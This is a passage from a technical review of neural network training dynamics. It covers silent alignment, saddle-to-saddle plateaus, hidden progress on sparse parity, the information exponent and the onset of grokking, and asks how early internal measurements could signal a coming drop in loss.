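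There is much less evidence for deeper nonlinear networks. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) reviews the theory of early alignment and describes extending it beyond two ReLU layers as largely an open problem. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports on larger models, including a transformer, with ordinary starting weights. The leading singular vectors of neighbouring layers aligned slightly soon after training began, then the alignment became more diffuse. The study compared layers with each other and not with the task, so it does not rule out silent alignment, but it shows that these models are far from the conditions the theory assumes.

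### What an observer could measure

The kernel alignment A, the angle of a hidden unit and the distance between two sets of singular vectors do not depend on overall size, so a computer can calculate them even when the weights are tiny, as long as the numbers stay within its precision. The amount of computation is a bigger concern, because the full kernel needs a list of gradients for every training example. One can use a small sample instead, as *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) did when it tracked the kernel on ten fixed examples through 800 passes of training a vision transformer. *Two Speeds of Learning* reduces the computation by including only the last layer's weights in the measure.

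Choosing a threshold for A is harder. For a wide two-layer linear network with 30 whitened inputs, A starts at about 0.18 and can only reach 0.35, because half of the kernel's growth is the same in every direction. This limit rises towards 1 as the network gets deeper, so waiting for A to approach 1 would miss the alignment in a shallow network. For nonlinear networks, no general formula gives the final value of A.

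Alignment also doesn't indicate when the loss will fall. In simulations by Martin and colleagues, networks with very different starting scales ρ followed almost the same alignment curve, but their losses fell at very different times. Alignment comes long before the loss falls because it doesn't depend on ρ, and for the same reason it can't be used to time the fall. To forecast the drop, an observer would also need the current size of the output and its growth rate.

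Some of this change is visible in the direction of the outputs rather than their size. In the worked example, the network's overall map is within 4° of the target at t = 3. If an answer counts as correct when it has the right sign, and the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, the network would already be right 98% of the time, although its loss would have fallen by only 0.04%. Features that align long before the loss falls may therefore not align before accuracy on a two-way choice improves.

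Tsikouras and colleagues proved that networks with four or more hidden ReLU units can compute exactly the same linear function with their units pointing in many different directions. Someone would therefore need access to the weights to tell whether the units had aligned.

A probe might miss the change too. If the first layer has at least as many units as inputs, random weights generally preserve all the information in the input, so a linear probe with plenty of examples could learn a linear target from the start of the network's training. Atanasov and colleagues calculated that alignment reduces the number of examples such a probe needs. A useful test would therefore give the probe very few examples and track how well it does as the network trains.

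Some networks learn without showing the signal. When Shan and Bordelon trained a Wide-ResNet at several output scales, the loss fell at the standard scale even though the kernel's structure hardly changed. In other networks, alignment comes late. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that a four-layer network trained with large learning rates gained much of its alignment in sudden rises partway through training, when the curvature of the loss surface dropped.

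Even a clear signal from the measure A concerns only the training data, because A uses the training labels. Martin and colleagues state that their theory describes how a network learns its dataset, not how well it generalises. A rise in A could be an early sign that the training loss is about to fall, but in grokking the training loss falls long before test performance improves.

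## What happens on each plateau when a nonlinear network moves from saddle to saddle?

Silent alignment describes one plateau followed by one drop in the loss, but a network can then reach another plateau with much of its task still unlearned. In 2021, Jacot, Ged and colleagues conjectured that deep linear networks with very small starting weights pass through a series of plateaus. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) summarise the conjecture in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*. Training starts near the saddle point where every weight is zero. It leaves in a direction that gives the network's overall map a rank of one, meaning the map contains a single input-output pattern. The network then approaches the best rank-one fit. If that fit is imperfect, it is another saddle point, and the network moves to rank two after another plateau. Training ends when the rank is high enough to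 fit the data.

Martin and colleagues proved that their two-layer linear networks behave this way as the starting weights shrink to zero. Each intermediate stopping point is a saddle with a definite downhill direction, and the network jumps to the next one when the moving threshold reaches another singular value. A nonlinear network has no fixed set of modes to learn one at a time, so a theory of its plateaus has to use a different unit of learning.

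### Dormant and active neurons

The theory in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the hidden units, or neurons, of a two-layer network. Each neuron combines the inputs using its input weights, applies an activation function such as ReLU, tanh or squaring, and multiplies the result by its output weights. The activation function must give zero for an input of zero. A neuron is dormant while its weights are too small to noticeably affect the network's output, and active afterwards.

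A neuron whose weights are all zero has a zero gradient. If the active neurons have reached a local best fit, the whole network is at a point where the gradient is zero, usually a saddle point. Near such a point, the remaining error e(x), the correct output minus the network's output, hardly changes. Neurons affect one another during training only through this error, so those with near-zero weights evolve independently of one another.

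Let θ be the list of all of a neuron's weights and f_θ(x) its contribution to the output. Its utility U(θ) is the average of f_θ(x)e(x) over the data. A high utility means that the neuron's output correlates with the remaining error, so that making the neuron larger would reduce the loss. Kunin and colleagues split θ into a size ‖θ‖ and a direction θ̄ = θ/‖θ‖, which change at the rates

dθ̄/dt = η‖θ‖^(κ−2) P∇U(θ̄)

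d‖θ‖/dt = ηκ‖θ‖^(κ−1) U(θ̄).

Here η is the learning rate, and P removes the part of the gradient that would change the neuron's length. The interaction order κ is the number of small weights multiplied together in the utility. It is 2 for a linear or ReLU neuron, which multiplies an input weight by an output weight, and 3 for a squaring neuron, where the input weights appear twice in the product.

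The neuron therefore turns in whichever direction raises its utility, and it grows faster as its utility rises. Its accumulated utility is the integral of κU(θ̄) over time. Solving the size equation shows that ‖θ‖ reaches 1 when η times the accumulated utility reaches

- ln(1/‖θ(0)‖) if κ = 2
- (‖θ(0)‖^(2−κ) − 1)/(κ − 2) if κ > 2.

Kunin and colleagues treat a neuron as active once its size reaches 1. The plateau ends when the first dormant neuron reaches that size. All the active neurons then adjust together until the loss stops falling. This takes much less time than the plateau, so the loss drops sharply. The new error defines new utilities for the remaining dormant neurons, which continue from the sizes and directions they had already reached.

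An active neuron can also become dormant again. In Pesme and Flammarion's example, a coefficient first grows with the wrong sign, and its neuron has to become dormant before the coefficient can grow with the right sign.

### How the interaction order changes the lead

A dormant neuron's direction settles before its size becomes large because the neuron only has to turn through some angle, whereas its size has to grow by a factor of about 1/α, where α is the initialisation scale. The direction also changes faster than the size in absolute terms, because ‖θ‖^(κ−2) is much larger than ‖θ‖^(κ−1) when ‖θ‖ is small. But this doesn't explain why the direction settles first, since the proportional growth rate, d ln‖θ‖/dt, contains the same power of ‖θ‖ as the turning speed.

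If κ = 2, neither rate depends on the neuron's size, so the two timescales are the same as in silent alignment. The direction settles in a fixed time, and the size takes a time of order log(1/α) to grow. If κ is above 2, small weights slow both processes, so both times scale as α^(−(κ−2)) and the direction settles after a roughly constant fraction of the plateau.

The difference is large even for a single neuron. Suppose it receives two independent, normally distributed inputs with variance one, and only the first is relevant. A linear neuron has to learn the function x₁, and a squaring neuron has to learn (x₁² − 1)/2. Both start with a weight of ε on each input and an output weight of zero, so their input weights point 45° away from the correct direction. With η = 1, the equations give these times:

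| Interaction order | Starting weight ε | Input weights within 4° | Size reaches 1 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (linear) | 0.01 | 3.35 | 4.95 | 1.60 (32%) |
| 2 (linear) | 0.0001 | 3.35 | 9.56 | 6.20 (65%) |
| 3 (squaring) | 0.01 | 106 | 110 | 4.1 (4%) |
| 3 (squaring) | 0.0001 | 10,612 | 11,106 | 494 (4%) |

The weight on the irrelevant input never changes, so the relevant weight has to grow about 14-fold before the weight vector points within 4° of the right direction. In the linear neuron, this takes the same time whatever the starting weight. In the squaring neuron, growth accelerates, so the weight stays close to its starting size for most of the plateau, and the plateau is nearly over by the time the weight has grown 14-fold.

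If the input weights only have to come within 20° of the correct direction, the squaring neuron's lead rises to about 24% of the wait, but that fraction still doesn't grow as ε shrinks. Linear networks with three or more layers behave similarly, as the earlier results on silent alignment showed.

A neuron's direction can also settle almost at once. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026), a neuron turns at a speed inversely proportional to its size, so very small neurons align while their size barely changes. Both neurons turn towards the same direction, then grow nearly together until they come close to a saddle point. Their early direction predicts the next plateau well but doesn't yet solve the task.

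### Forecasting the next drop

Alignment alone could not be used to time the fall in the loss. The size equation supplies what was missing, because a neuron's utility is nearly constant once its direction has settled. For κ = 2, the remaining wait is then about

ln(1/‖θ‖) / (2ηU(θ̄)).

When the linear neuron comes within 4°, this formula predicts a wait of 1.60 time units for ε = 0.01 and 6.22 for ε = 0.0001. The actual waits are 1.60 and 6.20. The corresponding formula for κ = 3 is also accurate to within 1% in the example. An observer could calculate these forecasts during training, but would need the training data, the current error and the weights of every neuron.

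A forecast for one neuron can still be wrong. If two dormant neurons turn towards the same feature, the first to activate may remove that feature from the remaining error. The other neuron then loses utility and has to turn towards something else. An observer would have to compare the forecasts for all the dormant neurons and recalculate them after every drop in the loss.

Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, proved that this kind of race occurs in two-layer ReLU networks when the training inputs are mutually orthogonal. They measured time in units of log(1/α) and let α shrink to zero. In this limit, the dormant neurons turn instantly after each jump and then hold their direction until the next. A neuron's size can be written as α^p, where p starts at 1 and falls during each plateau at a constant rate set by the training examples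 that the neuron could still help to fit. The neuron activates when p reaches zero. Neurons that don't activate during a plateau keep the size they have gained, so they start the next one closer to activation.

Town and colleagues calculated the whole sequence of jumps from the training data and the starting weights, without training the network. They then trained a network with six hidden neurons on 64 examples, and the loss dropped at the predicted times. The most complete forecast therefore requires no measurements from inside the network during training, as with the modes of a linear network. Like the theory of silent alignment, it concerns only the training loss.

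### Modular addition, one frequency at a time

Kunin and colleagues applied their theory to modular addition, the task on which Nanda and colleagues had found a circuit that adds by rotation. Kunin and colleagues used a network with a single hidden layer of squaring neurons. They chose a list of p numbers as a template and represented each number a by shifting the template a places in a circle. The network received the shifted templates for two numbers and had to produce the template shifted by their sum.

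Any such template is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the size of each wave's Fourier coefficient is its strength. Kunin and colleagues proved that a dormant neuron has the highest utility when its weights form waves at the frequency with the largest coefficient. The utility has no other local maximum, so from almost any starting direction the neuron will eventually turn towards that frequency. Once a group of neurons has fitted that frequency, it disappears from the remaining error, and the neurons that are still dormant turn towards the frequency with the next-largest coefficient. The network therefore learns the frequencies in decreasing order of coefficient size.

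The highest possible utility is proportional to the cube of the coefficient, so halving a coefficient makes a fully aligned neuron of a given size take eight times as long to grow. However, the neurons may already have grown during earlier plateaus.

To test the theory, the researchers trained a network of 18 neurons with p = 20. The template contained three frequencies, with coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory predicts a loss of 6.56 on the first plateau, 1.56 on the second and 0.31 on the third, before the loss reaches zero. The network acquired the three frequencies in the predicted order. A numerical run of Alternating Gradient Flows from the same starting weights closely followed the strength of each frequency in the trained network's output.

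The explicit formula for the jump times assumes that neurons align instantly, so it gives only the earliest time at which each jump could happen. This is a strong assumption when κ = 3, because alignment can take up most of the plateau. The numerical version avoids it by tracking the neurons as they align. The calculation of the loss levels is simplified too, because it assumes that the neurons in each group activate together, whereas the full method activates them one at a time.

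This experiment is not an example of grokking, because the network trained on all p² pairs and so had no unseen pairs on which its performance could improve later. The rule about coefficient size also doesn't predict which frequencies a network will learn first in most experiments on modular addition. Those experiments give each number its own input, which corresponds to a template with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and all the nonzero frequencies in that template have equal coefficients.

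### Simple solutions inside larger networks

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, address why the solution on each plateau is simpler than the next one. They count a solution as simple if the same kind of network could express it with few units. In a dense linear network, this means a map of low rank. In a dense ReLU network, it means an output with few kinks, the points where its slope changes. In a convolutional network, it means a solution that needs few kernels, the small filters that the network applies at every position of an image. In an attention network, it means a solution that needs few heads, the components that combine information from different positions in a sequence.

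A wide network can reproduce a narrower one exactly, for example by setting its spare units to zero. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the gradient is zero at a point in the narrow network, it is also zero at the matching point in the wide one. The best solution with one unit can therefore become a saddle point in a network with a hundred units.

Invariant manifolds connect these saddle points. An invariant manifold is a set of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves once inside. For instance, two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one. Zhang and colleagues propose that after leaving a saddle point, a network moves along a path close to a manifold with one more effective unit and approaches the next saddle point as the loss drops.

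Small random weights don't start exactly on such a manifold, so something has to bring the network close to one. Zhang and colleagues found two ways this can happen.

When each unit's contribution is linear in its input weights, all the units turn together towards the strongest mode of the data, as in silent alignment. Suppose the strongest mode has strength s₁, the next has strength s₂, and the weights start at scale ε. When the weights along the strongest mode reach order 1, those along the next are still only of order ε^(1−s₂/s₁). If ε = 10⁻⁴ and the strongest mode is twice as strong as the next, the weights along the weaker mode are then about 0.01.

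Differences between the units' starting weights can have the same effect. When contributions are quadratic in the input weights, as in attention without the softmax step, a unit that starts slightly ahead grows faster than the rest, so its lead widens. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v². If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the first reaches 1 at t = 99, when the second is still at 0.083. The published version, *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026), adds that separation by the data produces low-rank weights, whereas separation by the starting weights produces sparse ones, with a few large units and the rest near zero.

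The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which were tested in simulations. Adding units to a linear network hardly changed its loss curve. Adding heads to the attention network shortened its plateaus, because the largest starting values in a bigger sample tend to lie closer together. Making all the modes equally strong removed every plateau except the first in the linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention network.

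The most useful internal measure therefore depends on the architecture. The rank of the weights would reveal the next stage in a linear network, but the relative sizes of the heads would be more informative in the attention network. Even with the right measure, early structure doesn't guarantee another stage. Two-layer tanh networks develop rank-one weights at first, since tanh is nearly linear close to zero. But rank-one weights don't generally form an invariant manifold in a tanh network, so training may never approach the saddle point that the early alignment seems to predict.

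### What changes in deeper networks

Bantzis and colleagues studied how deep ReLU networks leave the first saddle point, where all the weights are zero. Near this point, the part of the loss that changes is proportional to ‖θ‖^L for a network with L layers, where θ now contains all the network's weights. The equations for direction and size have the same form as those for a single neuron, with L in place of κ. An escape direction is one that the weights keep as they grow. Each escape direction has a speed at which the weights escape along it, and the fastest is called the optimal escape direction.

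Bantzis and colleagues proved that, in that direction, the weight matrices of later layers are approximately rank one. The largest singular value in layer ℓ exceeds all the others by a factor of order ℓ^(1/4). This factor grows slowly and, ignoring constants, is only 2 at layer 16. The ReLU units in later layers also pass on their inputs almost unchanged, so those layers behave more like linear ones.

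The fastest escape from a saddle can require a rank above one in the early layers. For a three-layer network trained on eight evenly spaced points on a circle, with labels alternating between +1 and −1, the fastest escape direction with rank one in every layer has a speed of 0.414. A direction with rank two in the first layer has a speed of 0.5, and wider networks were more likely to escape along it. A measure that detects an escape only when every layer has become rank one could therefore miss it.

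The researchers also trained a six-layer network on handwritten digits. After the network left the first saddle point, each layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6, and a second appeared towards the end of training. These measurements support the predicted structure, but they came after the escape, so they don't show that the structure forms before behaviour changes.

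The length of the first plateau depends on how many layers start small. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* covers networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, in which the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at an ordinary scale. As ε shrinks, the plateau's length stays constant if r = 1, grows as log(1/ε) if r = 2, and grows as ε^(−(r−2)) if r is 3 or more. With four small layers, reducing their scale tenfold makes the plateau a hundred times longer. The total number of layers affects only the constant factor in these scaling laws.

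The wait is also inversely proportional to Γ, the length of the vector found by multiplying each input by its correct output and averaging the results. For each r, a single measurement on handwritten digits fixed the unknown constant. The formula then closely predicted the escape times at other starting scales and on photographs. The theory requires Γ to be above zero, so it does not cover tasks such as sparse parity, where no single component of the input correlates with the answer.

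A bound in the same paper makes it possible to estimate the lead. The misalignment of the network's approximately linear map is at most of order ε/ρ, plus a small extra error, where ρ is the strength with which the first layer transmits the useful signal. Guaranteeing a tenfold reduction in misalignment therefore requires ρ to grow about tenfold. In the paper's leading equation, ρ grows at a rate proportional to ρ^(r−1), so by then only 10% of the wait remains if r = 3, and 1% if r = 4. If r = 2 and ρ has to grow 10,000-fold in total before the escape, 75% remains. A deep network whose layers all start very small can thus have an extremely long plateau but very little of it left once its direction has settled.

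The first escape also doesn't show which nonlinear features the network will learn next. When a network has a single output, all the features of the target that correlate linearly with the inputs begin to grow together, in fixed proportions. The theory doesn't cover how the network learns the rest of each feature.

### Where the proofs stop

Kunin and colleagues proved that, as the starting weights shrink to zero, Alternating Gradient Flows gives the correct sequence of saddle points and jump times for diagonal linear networks, the networks Pesme and Flammarion studied. Town and colleagues extended rigorous results on the full sequence to ReLU networks, but only for orthogonal inputs. No general proof connects Alternating Gradient Flows to gradient flow, even for two-layer networks. For dense linear networks with correlated inputs, Kunin and colleagues conjecture explicit jump times, which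 simulations support.

Less has been proved about deep networks. Bantzis and colleagues described the best route away from the first saddle point, but did not prove that training finds it. Finding it can be computationally intractable in the worst case, even for shallow networks. They also left open whether the nearly rank-one layers stay that way until the next saddle point. Zhang and colleagues proved that the simple solutions and invariant manifolds exist in deep networks, but their analysis of how training moves between them covers only certain two-layer networks.

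All these leads also depend on how large the weights are at the start. In the formula for κ = 2, the required accumulated utility is ln(1/‖θ(0)‖), which falls to zero as the starting size approaches 1. There is then no dormant period in which the direction could settle first. Zhang and colleagues found that plateaus gradually shortened as they increased the scale of random starting weights. At intermediate scales, the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex, but their plateaus were less distinct. With large random starting weights, the networks generally did not move from saddle to saddle.

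Large initial weights can still produce plateaus if they are close to a suitable invariant manifold. When Zhang and colleagues initialized a linear network with large, low-rank weights plus a small random perturbation, the loss fell immediately and only later reached a series of plateaus.

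## How can a weak feature grow for most of training without changing accuracy?

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies sparse parity, a task that the theory of saddle escape in deep networks does not cover. It finds that weights can make steady progress while the loss and accuracy both look flat.

### A task with no partial credit

In sparse parity, the input is a string of n random bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner has to find out which k bits determine the label. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of bits.

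Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃, and a learner that has found the first two bits predicts x₁x₂. The prediction is right when x₃ is +1 and wrong when x₃ is −1, so its accuracy is 50%. Predicting x₁x₂x₇ is no better, because it is right only when x₃ and x₇ are equal. The product of any wrong set of bits has zero correlation with the label, however many of the right bits the set contains.

About 20 labelled examples would usually be enough to identify the set, since only one of the 19,600 candidates is likely to fit them all. But gradient descent normally relies on noisy estimates of correlations, and methods that do so need on the order of n^k computational steps.

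### The signal in the first gradient

A neuron's response correlates slightly with very many products of bits, and gradient descent can use these small correlations. Barak and colleagues illustrate this with a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1. The neuron is active when the bits add up to more than zero, so its activity depends on a majority vote of the bits. They use what they call the correlation loss, which is minus the label times the output, averaged over the data.

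The first gradient step changes weight i in proportion to the average of yxᵢ over the inputs that activate the neuron, where y is the label. If bit i is one of the k hidden bits, yxᵢ is a product of k − 1 bits, because xᵢ² = 1. Otherwise, yxᵢ is a product of k + 1 bits. A majority vote correlates more strongly with the shorter product if n is much larger than k.

The correlation between a function and the product of the bits in a set is the function's Fourier coefficient for that set. A function has a Fourier gap of γ at the hidden set S if removing any one bit from S always gives a coefficient at least γ larger, in absolute value, than adding any one bit to S. For a majority vote with n odd and k even, the first coefficient is (n − k)/(k − 1) times the second. (If k is odd, both are zero, and the neuron needs a bias term to break the symmetry.)

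With n = 51 and k = 4, the first step, averaged over all possible inputs, moves each relevant weight by 0.00115 and each irrelevant weight by 0.00007, both multiplied by the learning rate. The relevant weights therefore move about 16 times as far on average. However, the random variation from one example to the next is about 600 times larger than the signal for a relevant weight, so reducing the noise in one weight's gradient to the size of that signal would require averaging some 380,000 examples.

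Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn sparse parity this way if each batch contains on the order of n^k examples. The relevant bits can then be told apart from the others after a single step. In their experiments, networks also learned from batches as small as one example, where the signal has to build up over many steps. The theorem doesn't cover that case, or explain why the Fourier gap grew during training in one of their networks, a single neuron with a sine activation.

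### Evidence against random search

Barak and colleagues found several reasons to reject random search as the explanation for a long plateau followed by sudden success. A random search is most likely to end on its first try and less likely to end on each try after that, but in a million training runs, none succeeded much sooner than the typical run. The time to success also depended mostly on the starting weights. Runs with the same starting weights but different random batches finished at similar times.

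The researchers also trained networks with up to three million hidden units and found that the time to success levelled off as width increased. If each neuron were searching randomly and independently, a network a thousand times as wide should succeed about a thousand times as fast. Very wide networks mainly had fewer unusually slow runs.

These results rule out a search without memory, in which earlier steps don't affect how much longer the search will take. They don't show that an observer could measure anything useful. Barak and colleagues point out that a program that checks every set in a fixed order also has a progress measure, its step counter.

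### A network that multiplies

To show how progress can stay hidden, Barak and colleagues analysed a simplified network. It divides the input into k equal groups, each containing one hidden bit, takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the k sums together. Under gradient flow on the correlation loss, the irrelevant weights stay fixed, and each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1. If the relevant weights start at the same value w(0), they all follow

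dw/dt = w^(k−1).

For k = 3, the solution is w(t) = 1/(1/w(0) − t). Suppose each group has 10,000 bits and every weight starts at 0.01. The irrelevant weights together add noise with a standard deviation of about 1 to each group's sum, and the part of the output that carries the label has strength w³. The equation then gives:

| Time | Relevant weight w | Strength in the output, w³ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
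| 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 50.00003% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.000008 | 50.0002% |
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 50.03% |
| 97.1 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 51% |
| 99 | 1 | 1 | 66% |

The relevant weights grow throughout, but slowly while they are small. Their effect on the output is even smaller because it is a product of three small numbers. The correlation loss equals −w³, so it is also nearly flat while w is small.

Barak and colleagues proved that when k is at least 3, the share of training time that this network spends with an error of 49% or more approaches 100% as the groups get larger. In the example it is 97%. With only 100 bits in each group, it would be about two thirds for k = 3 and about 96% for k = 4. The network therefore spends nearly all of its training with an error that high only if the inputs are long or there are more than three hidden bits.

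### How early a detector can fire

The warning time in this network depends on the smallest weight the detector can pick up. Suppose behaviour counts as changed when w reaches 1, at t = 99. A detector that fires at w = 0.02 gives 49 time units of warning, about half the time before the change, and one that fires at w = 0.1 gives 9, about a tenth. For a threshold of d, the warning time is 1/d − 1, so halving a small threshold roughly doubles the warning time.

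The number of hidden bits matters too, just as the interaction order does for a single neuron. If the weights start at 0.01 and behaviour changes at 1, the lead as a share of the wait is:

| Hidden bits, k | Detector fires at 0.02 | Detector fires at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 50% |
| 3 | 49% | 9% |
| 4 | 25% | 1% |

In a deep linear network, the weights gave no more information than a careful measurement of the output. The same is true here in principle, since w is the cube root of the output strength, but the measurement would be impractical, so access to the weights helps on this task. At t = 50, accuracy is only 0.0002 percentage points above 50%, and an observer would need about 60 billion test questions to reduce the sampling error to that size.

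### Weight movement as a progress measure

Random batches make the irrelevant weights move at random, so an observer has to distinguish a growing weight from many fluctuating ones. Suppose a relevant weight drifts by β per step and every weight also takes random steps of typical size σ. After t steps, the drift is βt, while the largest random movement among n weights is about σ√(2t ln n). If β is one hundredth of σ and there are 50 weights, the drift exceeds the largest random movement after about 78,000 steps. Batches a hundred times larger would reduce this to about 780 steps, but training would use the same number of examples.

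Barak and colleagues used similar reasoning to choose their progress measure, the largest change in any weight since initialisation. While the loss and accuracy were flat, this measure grew in a clearly different way from how it grew in a network trained on noise. An observer can calculate it without knowing the hidden bits or the finished solution, unlike the measure that Nanda and colleagues built for modular addition. The comparison with noise is also a basic check for false alarms. However, Barak and colleagues did not set a threshold or measure the lead time. They also did not try to describe how the measure changes over time, so it cannot yet forecast when accuracy will rise.

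Some networks learn sparse parity without a plateau. In two-layer networks with 100 or 1,000 hidden units that raised their inputs to the power k, the error fell steadily from the start. The plateau also depends on the training method. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) tested two-layer ReLU networks on parity problems with up to 400 bits. Ordinary gradient descent went through a long plateau in test error, and a method that modifies the hidden layer's gradient shortened it.

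### The information exponent

An equation of the same form describes the search for a hidden direction. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, studied a learner that must find one unknown direction θ in N dimensions and uses each training example only once. Its weight vector has length one, and the overlap, m, is the cosine of the angle between that vector and θ. The average loss depends only on m. The information exponent, again written k, is the lowest power of m in the expansion of this loss around m = 0. While m is small, it grows at a rate proportional to m^(k−1).

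A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to θ, so m starts at around 1/√N. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that, apart from extra logarithmic factors when k is 2 or more, the number of examples needed to reach a substantial overlap grows as

- N if k = 1
- N log N if k = 2
- N^(k−1) if k ≥ 3.

Once the overlap is substantial, the learner needs only about N more examples to find the direction almost exactly. The search therefore uses nearly all the training data when k is 2 or more and N is large.

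Small changes to a task can alter the exponent. With normally distributed inputs, learning the function x³ has an exponent of 1, because a number correlates with its own cube. Subtracting 3x removes this correlation, so the exponent for x³ − 3x is 3. Apart from any noise in the labels, the loss is proportional to 1 − m³. It falls by 0.1% as the overlap m rises from 0 to 0.1, and by 12.5% as it rises from 0 to 0.5. Ben Arous and colleagues ran this task with N = 3,000. When the learner started from random weights, the search took up almost all of a run of 90 million examples, but when it started from an overlap of 0.5, it converged quickly.

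The overlap would be an excellent progress measure, but calculating it requires knowing θ, which the learner is trying to find. Even with θ, an early forecast would be rough because the timing of the search varied considerably between runs.

Brito (2026), in *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs*, found similar behaviour in a single neuron that learns without labels. The neuron can learn any one of K hidden features in its N inputs. Its learning time grows as N²/log K if the features have asymmetric distributions and as N³/(log K)² if they have symmetric ones. Extra features shorten this time only a little, by making it more likely that one of them starts slightly closer to the neuron's weights. Runs with between 10 and 160 inputs followed nearly the same curve once Brito aligned them at the point where the overlap reached 0.75. They differed mainly in how long the slow initial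 phase lasted.

The search can be much shorter if the target has an easier component. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, analysed wide networks whose output layer learns much faster than their hidden layer. In the cases they examined, the network learned the linear part of the target first, then the quadratic part, then the cubic part, with a plateau before each. These plateaus did not get longer as the number of input dimensions grew. This pattern does not hold if the linear part is missing.

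### Wide networks with many features

A wide network may have to find hundreds of features at once. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) studied a network with h hidden units that learns to imitate a fixed network with h random units. The number of inputs grows in proportion to h. For most activation functions, the learner first picks up the linear and quadratic parts of the target as a whole. Its units then collectively have the right statistics, but no unit matches any particular target unit. The loss stays on a plateau until individual units begin to match target units, a change Zhou and colleagues call specialisation.

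During this plateau, the overlap between a unit and its eventual match grows at a rate proportional to its own power r − 1. The exponent r is the lowest degree above two in the activation function's expansion into Hermite polynomials. It is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU. At the highest workable learning rate, specialisation takes a number of examples on the order of

h^r / (log h)^(r−2).

This is about h times as many as a single hidden feature with the same exponent would require, because each target unit contributes only a small part of the output.

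In simulations with a fixed learning rate and up to 560 hidden units, specialisation times followed the prediction for training without noise. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to "quadratic shielding", in which the linear and quadratic parts that the network has already learned constrain its weights and prevent much of the gradient noise from accumulating. They estimate that shielding could make specialisation about 75 times faster in ReLU networks, though it doesn't change how specialisation time grows with width.

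Width also makes a growing feature harder to spot. Among 560 random overlaps, the largest is typically about 3.6 standard deviations from zero, so an overlap must exceed this to look unusual. Overlaps that later specialise tend to start near that level. If an overlap must double from there to be detected, the growth equation implies that, in a very wide network, about half of the wait remains for r = 3 and a quarter for r = 4. Calculating these overlaps also requires the target network. Zhou and colleagues call finding signs of the same stages without it a challenge for future work.

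A network trained on too small a dataset may never learn a weak feature, however long training continues. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, calculated what the best possible learner could recover from a given number of examples when some features contribute more to the output than others. The overlap between the learner's estimate and a feature stays at zero until the number of examples passes a threshold, and then it jumps. At a given level of remaining error, a feature half as strong needs four times as many examples. The derivation is not rigorous, but simulations agreed with it. These jumps happen as the dataset grows, not as training continues, so they don't measure how long before a change in behaviour a feature could be detected.

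### When training reuses its data

The information exponent applies to learners that see each example once. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, analysed the first two gradient steps in wide networks. When each step used a fresh batch, the network could pick up only directions with an exponent of 1. When the second step reused the first batch, it could also pick up directions with higher exponents, given suitable step sizes. An estimate of the wait based on the information exponent may therefore be far too long for a network that trains repeatedly on the same data.

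Early training can also determine whether a model finds hidden structure. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) describes attention models in which some quantities settle quickly and others change slowly. If the fast quantities settle where the gradient towards the hidden structure is above zero, the model begins to find that structure after on the order of d² log d examples, where d is the input dimension. If that gradient is zero at every uninformative setting, the model does not find the structure within that number of examples.

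Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, studied two-layer networks that train repeatedly on a fixed dataset. They call a direction hard if knowing the label doesn't change the input's average value along it. For example, if z is the input's value along a direction and the label is z², the label doesn't reveal whether z is positive or negative. They proved that when the input dimension is large, the weights have essentially no overlap with the hard directions after any fixed number of training steps. The earliest sign of a feature may therefore not be in the weights.

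The curvature of the loss can already point towards these hard directions. Montanari and Wang analysed the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the number of examples per input dimension is above a threshold, the Hessian develops an isolated negative eigenvalue. The loss curves downwards along the corresponding eigenvector, which partly overlaps with the hard directions. Below the threshold, no eigenvector of the Hessian overlaps with them.

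For a single neuron learning z², the predicted threshold was about 6 examples per dimension, close to where training began to succeed in simulations. In one run with 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell first, and only later did the neuron align with the hidden direction and generalise, as in grokking. This delay grows as the amount of data falls towards the threshold. Montanari and Wang's proof covers the curvature early in training. Their argument that this curvature drives the later learning is heuristic, although simulations support it. If it is right, measuring curvature could give warning long before the feature is learned, in a run where measuring only the weights would give none. The curvature signal would also be absent in runs with too little data to learn the feature, which would help avoid false alarms.

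## How does a generalising circuit displace a memorising one?

A feature can go unnoticed because it is still weak, but in grokking even a strong circuit can, because a memorising circuit outweighs it on unseen questions. The clearest example is the addition network of Nanda and colleagues.

### Adding by rotation

The network gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and its answer is the one with the highest score. For two numbers a and b, it calculates the scores in three steps:

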